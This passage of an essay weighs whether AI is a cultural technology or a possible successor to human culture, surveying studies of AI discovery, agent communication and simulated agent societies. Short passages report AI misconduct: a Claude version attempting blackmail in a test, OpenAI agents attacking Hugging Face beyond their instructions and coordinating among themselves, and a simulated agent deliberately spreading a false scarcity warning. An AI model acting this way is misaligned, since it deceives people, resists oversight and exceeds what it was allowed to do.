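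Underwood expects large models to extend culture in a comparable way, by letting people edit the habits and genres behind a text as well as the text itself. In an early example, users of the image generator Midjourney choose between pairs of pictures, and the program turns their choices into a code for a visual style that may have no name. They can then apply more or less of that style to any picture. Anthropic did something cruder when it turned up one internal feature in an experimental version of Claude, and the model began steering every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Underwood admits that a future in which people can edit culture like this "could be very dark".

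### Who gains from the summary?

Something can be a technology and still do harm. Print helped spread the ideas behind the French Revolution, and Farrell and colleagues think that comparing large models to print should make people expect larger effects from them, both good and bad.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses an example from nineteenth-century Chicago to show how a simplification can move money from one group to another. Grain merchants there sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Suppose the top grade required wheat to be at least 90% clean. A grain elevator owner could buy one bushel at 98% and a lower-grade bushel at 82%, mix them into two bushels at 90%, and sell both as top grade. The farmer who grew the cleaner wheat was paid nothing for the extra quality, while the other farmer got only the lower grade's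 price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

The consequences can be much worse when a government trusts a bad summary. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

Large models raise the same issue, because a few companies own the most powerful ones. Writers and publishers have always needed each other, but their interests conflict because publishers want to get work cheaply. With a large model, one company can draw on nearly everybody's work at once. Farrell and his co-authors worry that the owners could keep most of the benefit. A company or government can also decide which topics a model avoids, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Power would probably be less concentrated if small, cheap models became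 good enough for most purposes.

Earlier technologies became safer partly because people built institutions around them through long political struggles, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Anyone who sees AI as a tool therefore has just as much reason to regulate it as someone who fears a machine takeover, though perhaps with different rules.

### When the tool carries out the task

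The view that models only produce text was easier to defend in March 2025, when the *Science* article appeared. That month, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. This is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, though the model may finish much sooner. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. Both groups work at METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's original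 figures showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months, and the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

A model can do such work because engineers connect it to an ordinary program that carries out its instructions, which Farrell (2026) calls a harness in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*. For example, the model writes an instruction to run a test, the harness runs it and adds the error message to the text, and the model continues from there. This can happen hundreds of times in one task. The model is still producing text, but that text now affects the world, and the results shape what the model writes next.

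Developers also train models on outcomes. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This changes the earlier story about rare patterns. Suppose the standard way to attack some kind of problem makes up 99% of a model's attempts and works 10% of the time, while an unusual way makes up 1% and works 60% of the time. Next-word training on human examples in those proportions would keep the unusual way at 1%. Now suppose developers keep only the successful attempts and retrain the model to match them. The odds in favour of the unusual way grow sixfold each round:

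| Round | Share of attempts that use the unusual way |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 93% |

People may have supplied both methods, the problem and the checking program. But the final proportions of the two methods now reflect what works rather than what people do, and a model can arrive at them even if nobody has noticed that the unusual method is better. This is a serious problem for Gopnikism, which relies on the idea that models cannot learn from contact with anything outside the text. The model does learn from the checking program, even though that program is a very small part of the world outside the text.

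Outcome training works best where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Newsroom America reports that this training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

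These results show that the agents of late 2026 perform unevenly and that people still supply much of the judgement. They don't rule out that the systems are agents, because an employee who fails to meet the standard is an agent too.

### Storybooks that act

Shalizi and Farrell (2026) respond to the point about agents in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They compare AI agents to the illiterate singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could perform epics that lasted for hours without having memorised them. They built a new version each time from a stock of heroes, fights and phrases they had learned. In the same way, an agent combines pieces of written culture into a story about solving a problem, and the harness turns the story into action.

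This explains some strange AI behaviour rather well. After a version of Claude tried to blackmail people in a test, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, so the model had acted out the kind of story it learned from.

The comparison with traditional singers also weakens the case for calling models tools. Singers kept an oral culture alive and changed it, and nobody would call them tools of the epics they sang. If the outcomes of thousands of attempts reshape a model, its stock of stories increasingly includes some that no person told. How far that can go depends on whether models can make real discoveries and whether agents can learn from one another.

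### Markets and states have no minds either

Another reply applies however a model is trained. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems with an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose the word "drive" because "purpose" seemed too human. A market can close a town's only factory, and a state can fight a war for years, although neither has a mind. So an AI system that acts on the world, even over a long task, doesn't necessarily have a mind or want anything for itself.

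This is a good answer to people who infer that an AI has a mind because it can complete a long task. It does less to settle whether AI could be a successor, because taking over cultural evolution may not require a mind. Under Blackmore's test, machines need only copy, vary and select information. And if mindless markets and states can expand relentlessly and treat people "like straw dogs", as Shalizi put it, mindless AI might too.

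The reply also relies on a broad sense of "tool". A can manufacturer uses the price of tin, and a minister uses a bureaucracy, but nobody uses the whole world market for their own ends. Farrell and his co-authors could fairly answer that they mostly write "technology", and that a technology needs no single user. But if "technology" covers systems that nobody directs, a cultural technology can also be an independent line of cultural evolution, so calling AI a cultural technology is no longer an argument against succession.

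Markets and states do differ from AI agents in that people are their working parts. A story Shalizi retells illustrates this. By January 1956, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program on it. By following the cards, they proved theorems. The group worked like a machine, but it would have stopped if its members had stopped taking part.

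A market is like that group on a much larger scale. When people refuse to buy or officials refuse to obey, the system changes, because it consists of what they do. AI agents also depend on people for electricity, chips and money, but people no longer have to carry out the process themselves, so it can run for a while in a direction that none of them chose.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked the agents to play the part of hackers, but not to attack Hugging Face. Shalizi and Farrell describe how one agent had apparently dropped out of the attack, then rejoined when another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. They attribute this to a change of storyline, and they may well be right. Even if so, the agents were not serving the ends of the people who had set them to work. A chainsaw that kicks back doesn't serve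 its owner's ends either and is still a tool, but unlike these agents, it can't send messages to others of its kind.

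## Can AI make discoveries that people then learn and pass on?

Alison Gopnik expects large models to be much better at passing on discoveries than at making them, and her group ran some of the first experiments on the question. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which works within what people already know, from innovation, which goes beyond it. Someone who has seen a two-foot ladder reach a shelf needs only a small step to infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. Drawing a circle by tracing the bottom of a teapot takes a bigger step, because it depends on noticing the teapot's round base, which is unrelated to its usual purpose.

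### A ruler, a teapot and a stove

In each problem, participants had to do a job without the usual tool and choose one of three replacements. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here. In a separate part, participants chose which of the same objects went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The models sometimes changed their answers when the options came in a different order, so the researchers gave them each question six times, once for every possible order.

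| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would give a score of about 33%. Text-davinci-003 had the lowest score, 9%, which is too far below 33% to be the result of guessing. The most likely explanation is that word associations repeatedly led it to choose the ruler. GPT-4 is a much weaker example. It did clearly worse than the adults, but it scored only nine points below the children, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference.

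The group also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds who were free to play with a virtual version worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given the children's observations in words failed to infer the rule. The made-up word "blicket" was meant to keep anyone from relying on what they had learned from others, but some models cited the group's own published articles as the source of their answers.

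Yiu and colleagues concluded that large models "are not innovators themselves", though their subtitle ends with "(Yet)". They also said that AI systems that learn by acting and seeing what happens might come closer to how children find things out. The models they tested are now more than three years old.

### A conjecture from 1946

Suppose you mark n points on a plane and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a well-chosen spacing gives a count that grows slightly faster than n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof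 that nine mathematicians worked through by hand.

Erdős's grid works because of numbers such as 3/5 + 4i/5, which lie exactly one unit from zero in the complex plane. Adding such a number to any point gives another point one unit away, so a grid fine enough to allow many different steps of this kind contains many pairs of points at distance one. The model used the same idea but replaced the ordinary complex fractions with a sequence of richer number systems. Each system behaves like a grid in a space with many dimensions, and the number of dimensions grows without limit along the sequence. These grids have far more steps whose length is one in every coordinate. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point projects the grid onto the plane, where the steps still have length one.

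Most of the components came from people. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work by several groups of mathematicians, and say that others had thought of using such number systems to look for counterexamples. The new step was letting the number of dimensions grow without limit. Most experts may also have believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to spend months trying to disprove it.

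People then improved on the result. The mathematician Will Sawin read the proof and saw that one prime number could replace the many that the model had used. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 1.014. For the extra factor n^ε to reach 2, the number of points must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits with the smaller exponent, but only 22 digits with Sawin's. The disproof caused an "upsurge in interest", according to Senger (2026), who responded with *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt to show that the best known upper limit, which grows like n^(4/3), is too high.

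This comes close to Mesoudi and Thornton's minimum for cumulative culture, except that a machine made the first change. People learned it and made the first round of improvements within weeks.

### Is recombination enough?

AI has produced too many mathematical results in 2026 for its success to be a fluke. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the paper calls normal for research at this level. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before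 in the history of science.

Most of OpenAI's October results are general proofs and only 21% are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. This suggests that the AI did more than search enormous numbers of cases for counterexamples. The unit distance proof is a counterexample, but no amount of checking small cases would have found it.

Some apparent discoveries are rediscoveries. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, keeps a list of Erdős's problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. In some cases a solution had existed for years. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but a good library catalogue does the same thing. Rediscovery can't explain the unit distance result, because there was no earlier disproof to find.

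OpenAI's model learned a trick from human mathematics and used it where no person had, which bears on the objection that models only recombine what people have already thought of. The trick, a favourite of the mathematician Roman Sauer, replaces one kind of geometric space with a stranger object from another field. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' comments on the October release. In it, Sauer describes finding the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

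But this is also how Muthukrishna and Henrich describe much of human invention. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* goes further and reports that researchers can use a scientific field's publications to predict which discoveries two independent groups will make at nearly the same time. If a culture puts an idea within reach of several people at once, even a celebrated discovery is partly a product of what the discoverer inherited. Anyone who says the model's use of Sauer's trick was not an innovation would have to say the same of many human inventions.

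It can still be hard to say whose innovation a result is. In *About FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI treats the unit distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics on its own. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It refused to count one joint solution after an author said that sharply separating the human reasoning from the machine reasoning would be practically impossible. djbinder credits the year's most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models.

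So we can no longer say that large models transmit but do not innovate, though imitating text may not be enough by itself for innovation. Training on outcomes is closer to the trial and error that Yiu and colleagues thought was missing. But a computer can check a proof without observing anything outside it, whereas reasoning alone can't reveal which blocks light up a new machine. We therefore can't tell from success in mathematics how well the same models would discover how unfamiliar things behave.

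### Taking a loss on purpose

The people who quickly picked up the unit distance proof were some of the best mathematicians in the world. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people would learn a machine's discovery and keep passing it on after the machine was gone.

Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and every link won or lost some points, from −50 to +400. Players could see only the links leading out of the point they were on. A cautious player could shuttle between links worth 200 and finish with at most 2,000 points. The links worth 400 were accessible only to somebody who had first taken three losses of 50. That strategy could bring in

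3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. The machines were small neural networks trained only on this game, by trial and error. They practised on 1,000 of the game's networks in about five minutes, while the people in the first generation practised on six.

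Each participant in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves on a network, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this on four networks, they played four more by themselves, and the next generation learned from those four games. No participant saw the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

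Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Lack of time was part of the problem, but people also avoided losses. One participant wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". Players who moved at random would have taken three losses nearly three times as often as the participants did, and people in the first generation grew more reluctant to take losses as they practised.

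In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. People were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation in nine of the 15 populations, but the other six had lost it. On average, the first learners scored 405 points more than those in the human-only populations, and the last learners scored 229 more. After watching others play, about 40% of the people in the mixed populations could describe the idea of accepting losses, compared with 2% in the human-only ones. The next generation never saw these descriptions and had to work the idea out from the moves.

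By the final generation, every player in the mixed populations had a line of teachers going back to a machine, and none had one going back to a first-generation human player. By Robin Hanson's definition, these people were partly the descendants of a tiny neural network. Nobody would conclude that they owed the network loyalty, which is another reason to doubt how much we can conclude about AI from the word "descendant".

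Henrich's model of skill would predict failures like these six in such small groups. If only one of the eight players still uses the strategy and each learner sees five of the eight, a learner has a 5/8 chance of seeing that player. If 40% of those who see the player learn the strategy, each learner has a 25% chance of learning it, and the chance that none of the eight learners does is (1 − 0.25)⁸, or about 10%. A population that repeatedly drops to a single expert will therefore eventually lose the strategy.

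### Three conditions

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change human culture in a lasting way if it is hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. They found it difficult to design a task that met all three conditions. In the first of ten rounds of pilot studies, participants couldn't repeat the winning strategy even after seeing it. In the second, only four in ten could repeat it with written instructions. When the researchers simplified the task, most people learned the strategy, but some also discovered it without help. The final version hid the parts of the network that a player hadn't reached, and replaced a precise sequence of losses with a simple rule to take a loss whenever one was available.

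The experiment shows that people can inherit a strategy from a machine. It doesn't measure how often they will, because the researchers searched for a task on which this would happen, and real problems aren't adjusted that way.

To vary the conditions more freely, they also built a simulation of 20 generations with 20 agents each. Agents choose between an obvious strategy and a better one that is harder to find. If an agent makes K attempts, spends a share q of them on the better strategy, and has a chance d of succeeding each time, its chance of finding that strategy is

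1 − (1 − qd)^K

"Human" agents make ten attempts and spend only 1% of them on the better strategy, because it looks unpromising. "Machine" agents can make many more, with or without the same prejudice. If d is one in 10,000, the formula gives these chances:

| Agent | Attempts | Share spent on the better strategy | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Machine | 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
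| Prejudiced machine | 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Unprejudiced machine | 100,000 | 50% | 99% |

More effort alone doesn't do much for a prejudiced machine. This may be relevant to the unit distance problem, where a model looked for a counterexample even though many experts believed the conjecture.

Learning matters as much as discovery. Suppose nine out of ten agents who study a user of the better strategy pick it up. If agents choose their teachers at random, the share of users shrinks by a tenth each generation and falls to about 14% of its original level after 19 rounds of teaching. If they can identify the highest scorers, nearly all of them learn from a user, and the strategy can remain common indefinitely. In the simulation, discoveries died out when they were too difficult to learn, and did so more easily when luck had a large effect on scores or agents paid less attention to scores. Choosing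 good teachers mattered less when machines were present in every generation, because the machines could reintroduce whatever people had lost.

A strategy that appears to work better may not be better. The game's score measured exactly what players wanted, but a machine could also find a way to sell more loans or win more votes that people had avoided for good reasons, and it would spread by the same mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues accept that some machine strategies might be undesirable, and that distrust of machines might stop people from adopting good ones. Their participants couldn't act on either concern because they didn't know who was a machine.

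### Go, chess and proteins

Go meets all three conditions. AlphaGo played millions of games against a copy of itself and found strategies that observers called "alien", although people had been playing Go for thousands of years. The advantage was easy to see because the program beat the world champion Lee Sedol. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that human players have since become significantly better, and that opening moves have changed in subtler ways that look less alien when compared with the game's history. AI has been a source of culture in this case, because people can use what they learned from AlphaGo without a computer.

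In chess, researchers extracted concepts from an AI system and showed grandmasters a few examples of each, and the grandmasters then applied them. This is good evidence that experts can learn from a machine, but it doesn't show that they pass on what they learn. For a lasting change in chess culture, the concepts would have to spread from those grandmasters to their pupils and opponents. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest choosing which concepts to teach by first checking whether one AI can teach them to another.

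AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, meets two of the conditions but fails the third. It does something people can't do, and its success is clear, but nobody has learned to do it by studying AlphaFold. If every copy of the program disappeared, scientists could still use the predictions it had already made but would be no better at making new ones themselves. AlphaFold is therefore a tool, though this could change if somebody worked out how to explain its methods.

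Mathematics has both kinds of case, sometimes in one paper. A theorem is easy to pass on, and mathematicians can rely on it in their own work without following the proof. The method behind it becomes part of human culture only when somebody understands it. Sawin and his colleagues worked out the method behind the unit distance proof in a few weeks, but that work has barely begun for the October results. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of these results come with a complete proof that a computer can check, but that only ten come with even a summary of the model's attempts. In the collection by Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Henry Wilton says that the write-ups vary wildly in quality and will take months to digest, and he accuses OpenAI of damaging the community that would have to do the work.

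Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers "if and when" they understood them. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding and the applications to AI too. The October results would then be more like AlphaFold than Go, and people would have many true statements that they couldn't extend without AI.

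None of these cases amounts to succession. In the network game, the machines introduced one new variant, and people did all the copying and choosing after that. This enriched human culture, as gunpowder did when it arrived from China. With AlphaFold, the skill does stay in the machine, but people choose the proteins and decide what to do with the predictions. The program would not continue the work on its own if they lost interest.

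Dependence on such tools could still bring succession closer. The more of a society's abilities depend on systems that people can't learn from, the less it needs human learners to preserve them. Brinkmann and colleagues add that AI systems increasingly train on one another's outputs and could pass on useful strategies in forms that people can't read. They suggest that human and machine cultures might eventually diverge as a result.

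## Can AI systems build up a culture among themselves?

Brinkmann and colleagues think human and machine cultures might diverge, but this can happen only if machines can sustain a culture among themselves. An independent machine culture needs at least four things. Machines have to learn from one another, and what they learn has to last long enough for later machines to use it. Their performance has to improve over generations, or they will have traditions but no cumulative culture. Selection also has to come from something other than people, because people who choose which variants survive are still directing the culture. Blackmore's test for a third replicator is easier to pass because it doesn't require improvement.

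### Who uses a message board?

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they had begun communicating with one another before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, including Henrich's co-author Michael Muthukrishna, studied when agents begin communicating in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026).

In one experiment, five copies of the same model worked in separate workspaces, each trying to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each function took six numbers, only three of which mattered. In the main comparison, a copy could try eight inputs per function and see the results. All five copies had the same functions, so they could have pooled their results to get up to 40 observations of each one. In some runs the copies were told about a message board, but they weren't told about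 any other agents or asked to use the board. Each copy's score depended only on its own predictions. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always answering zero would score about 0.5.

The researchers tested 13 models from five companies. Eleven of them compare as follows:

| Model | Messages per run | Gain in score from having the board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | .104 |
| Argon 4 | 29 | .314 |
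| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | .113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | Little or none |
| Fable 5.1 | 5 | Little or none |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | Little or none |
| Flash 3.8 | 1 | Little or none |
| GPT-6 Luna, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 0 | None to speak of |

Models that did well alone tended to post more, but ability doesn't fully explain how much they posted. Argon, a Google model, did only slightly better alone than Anthropic's Fable but posted about six times as much. Argon's score rose from .629 to .943. If it did equally well on every function, its squared error fell by roughly 90%.

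Argon seems to have gained so much because its copies planned together. In one run, some copies waited to use their tries until another had reported which inputs looked important, and then they tested different things. In a comparable run, the Astra copies didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tries on each function. Fable's copies mostly worked alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help the others.

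Research on human social learning predicts that people rely on others more when learning alone is hard and when the others face a similar problem. The prediction about similarity roughly held for the four models that communicated in this part of the study. All four posted more, on average, when their copies shared functions, though the effect was statistically clear only in some of them. Sol's messages suggest that sharing functions did more to keep a conversation going than to start one. With 16 tries per function, its copies posted about equally often before reading anything from a peer, whether or not they shared functions. After reading, they posted about 32 further messages per run if they shared all their functions and about eight if they shared none.

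The results for difficulty fitted the theory less well. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer tries, as expected. But Sol and Astra posted most with eight or 16 tries and less with only four, when they should have needed the most help. Their peers also had less to offer with four tries, so a more careful version of the theory could account for this, though the experiment can't separate the effect of needing help from the effect of having less help available.

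Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the board and left a note in which a fictitious agent asked for data. They put the note in a folder that the instructions never mentioned. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run in which they had four or eight tries. Luna never answered, although 149 of its 150 copies found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

Some models learn from one another without instructions, at least when an opportunity to do so already exists. But every run started from nothing, so no agent inherited anything from an earlier group. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers. A culture needs either agents that can work as long-lived peers or records that outlast the agents.

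### What a short note leaves out

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge one agent can pass to the next in a note. Liu prepared 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The games use made-up names, so models can't rely on anything they have read. A 300-character note can hold all the rules of a game, and even the weakest model won about 96% of the time with a note the designer had written.

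One agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned more slowly in chains. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had by its fourth game. The gap was larger for the other two.

Liu then varied what the writer of the note could read and what the next player received. These are Sol's average scores, out of five, for the last four games in each series, on the ten games where it had lost most:

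| What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every game so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every game | No note | 4.24 |

The chain of notes scores 2.59 points lower than the single agent. Changing the player accounts for none of this gap, since a newcomer with the full record does as well as the veteran. Limiting the record to 300 characters lowers the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowers it by a further 1.82 points, about 70% of the gap.

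Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only over several games. One game isn't enough for an agent to identify which of its observations matter, so it leaves most of them out of its notes, and the next agent can't compare them with its own. Sol's notes fit this account. A rule recorded correctly in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Asking the agents to list their evidence or keep a tidy ledger hardly helped.

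The chains improved up to the last game, so they meet Mesoudi and Thornton's minimum for cumulative culture. Like the paper planes of Fay and colleagues, they fail the stricter definition, because a single learner did better than the whole chain. Liu mentions a similar experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of human players did about as well as individuals with unlimited tries. Unlike Liu's agents, those players faced the same situation each time.

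The result for newcomers with the full record may matter more for machine culture than the losses do. An agent can take over all of its predecessor's experience, which no human apprentice can do, as long as somebody has stored the record and the agent can read all of it. Machines could then retain culture much better than people, though they would still need to shorten the record at some point because it grows with every generation.

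### Notes that outlive their writers

Liu decided who wrote to whom and when, whereas *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which the agents decide this themselves. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, start on a grid with scattered food. They lose energy at every step and die when it runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest. They can give energy away, steal it, have offspring and write notes. The notes stay on the grid after their writers die, and other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them.

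Agents used the notes to mark paths, record where food was and plan how to share it. In one run, agents left notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub". Others answered with manifestos for independence, and later notes included threats to punish unauthorised cooperation. One agent falsely warned that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep the others away.

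Small changes to the set-up decided whether a society lasted:

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
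| Agents cannot see any notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents with instructions to be creative wrote constantly, forgot to eat and had almost no offspring. Abundant food didn't keep populations alive either. The populations that survived longest were those whose agents couldn't see the notes (last row), even though these agents were less generous and more aggressive. *TerraLingua* suggests that they survived longer because they had less to think about. There is no sign that culture helped these societies stay alive, which is the main thing it did for the human societies that Henrich describes. But each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

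*TerraLingua* clearly has learning and retention. Agents also do much of the selecting, because they decide which notes to keep, revise or destroy, although the researchers' energy rules determine which agents survive. Improvement is harder to establish. A Claude model traced which notes descended from which and found branching lines from first greetings to a detailed master plan for sharing energy, but later notes can be more elaborate without being better.

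Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, made it as hard as they could for agents to retain information. Three agents took turns, and each forgot its turn as soon as it ended. They shared only a message system and a text store that decayed. Letters in older entries changed at random, and the system deleted each entry after about 16 rounds. The instructions told the agents that they were curious and creative, and encouraged them to "Explore and play!"

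In each 100-round run, the agents wrote between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about the length of a novel. They kept returning to the same invented places and characters, and some names lasted for almost the whole run. These names could survive only if agents kept reading old entries and writing them out again. This resembles the reconstruction Sperber sees in human culture.

This culture depended heavily on one line of instruction. Without a directive to explore, an agent would typically check its messages, find nothing and conclude that it had no work to do. When the instruction was "Research create play!", the agents tended to begin with project plans and imitation academic papers. Jones and Hauert didn't test a store that never decays, so they can't say whether the decay drove the agents to cooperate. Their measurements show that themes persisted and that the texts retraced their own earlier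 passages more than human novels do, but not that anything improved.

Desmarais (2026) reports on five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, that the company Emergence AI ran for just over two weeks. Some agents turned to theft and intimidation, and a whole society collapsed.

### Improvement through checking

The clearest improvement comes from a much more tightly controlled system. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small language models from different developers solve mathematical problems and check one another's solutions. A solution entered a shared memory only if every other model accepted it. The models also ranked accepted solutions, for example by clarity, and the system kept the best. It then trained all four models on the memory's contents and made the next round's starting problems harder or easier depending on how well the models had done.

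The models averaged about 41.5% on four sets of test questions before the process and 54.8% afterwards. Zhuang then removed the parts of the system one at a time. The average fell to 49.6% without the shared memory, 45.5% without the training on accepted solutions, and 37.8% without the checking. That last score is lower than the models' starting average, apparently because they were learning from each other's unchecked mistakes.

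Checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes. In Zhuang's experiment, mixed groups of models improved faster than groups of similar models. Checking is also easier in mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Four models that share a prejudice could all approve a false claim about history and then train on it.

This system learns, retains what it learns and improves, and its models vote on what survives. People still do much of the selecting, because Zhuang chose mathematics, required unanimity and decided that the models should train on the winning answers. If Zhuang had stopped the program, the system would not have restarted itself.

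### Selection or just a habit of rewriting?

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment on selection among language models. Their agents played a game in which one player can give up resources to help another. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but repeating the experiment with newer ones wouldn't show whether selection caused the increase. If Claude tends to make each new strategy a little more generous than the last, generosity will rise even if survivors are chosen at random.

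*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets run with and without selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication problems with five-digit numbers. They differed only in the standing instructions that came with each question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, while another charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with the altered version. In the version without selection, the agents that disappeared and the ones Claude copied were chosen at random.

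| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half as much as in the market with fines. With only ten runs, this could be luck, or Claude may tend to add more careful guidance whenever it rewrites instructions. Anyone who had run only the market with fines would have credited selection with the entire rise. The collapse in accuracy under the token charge is different, because accuracy rose when there was no selection.

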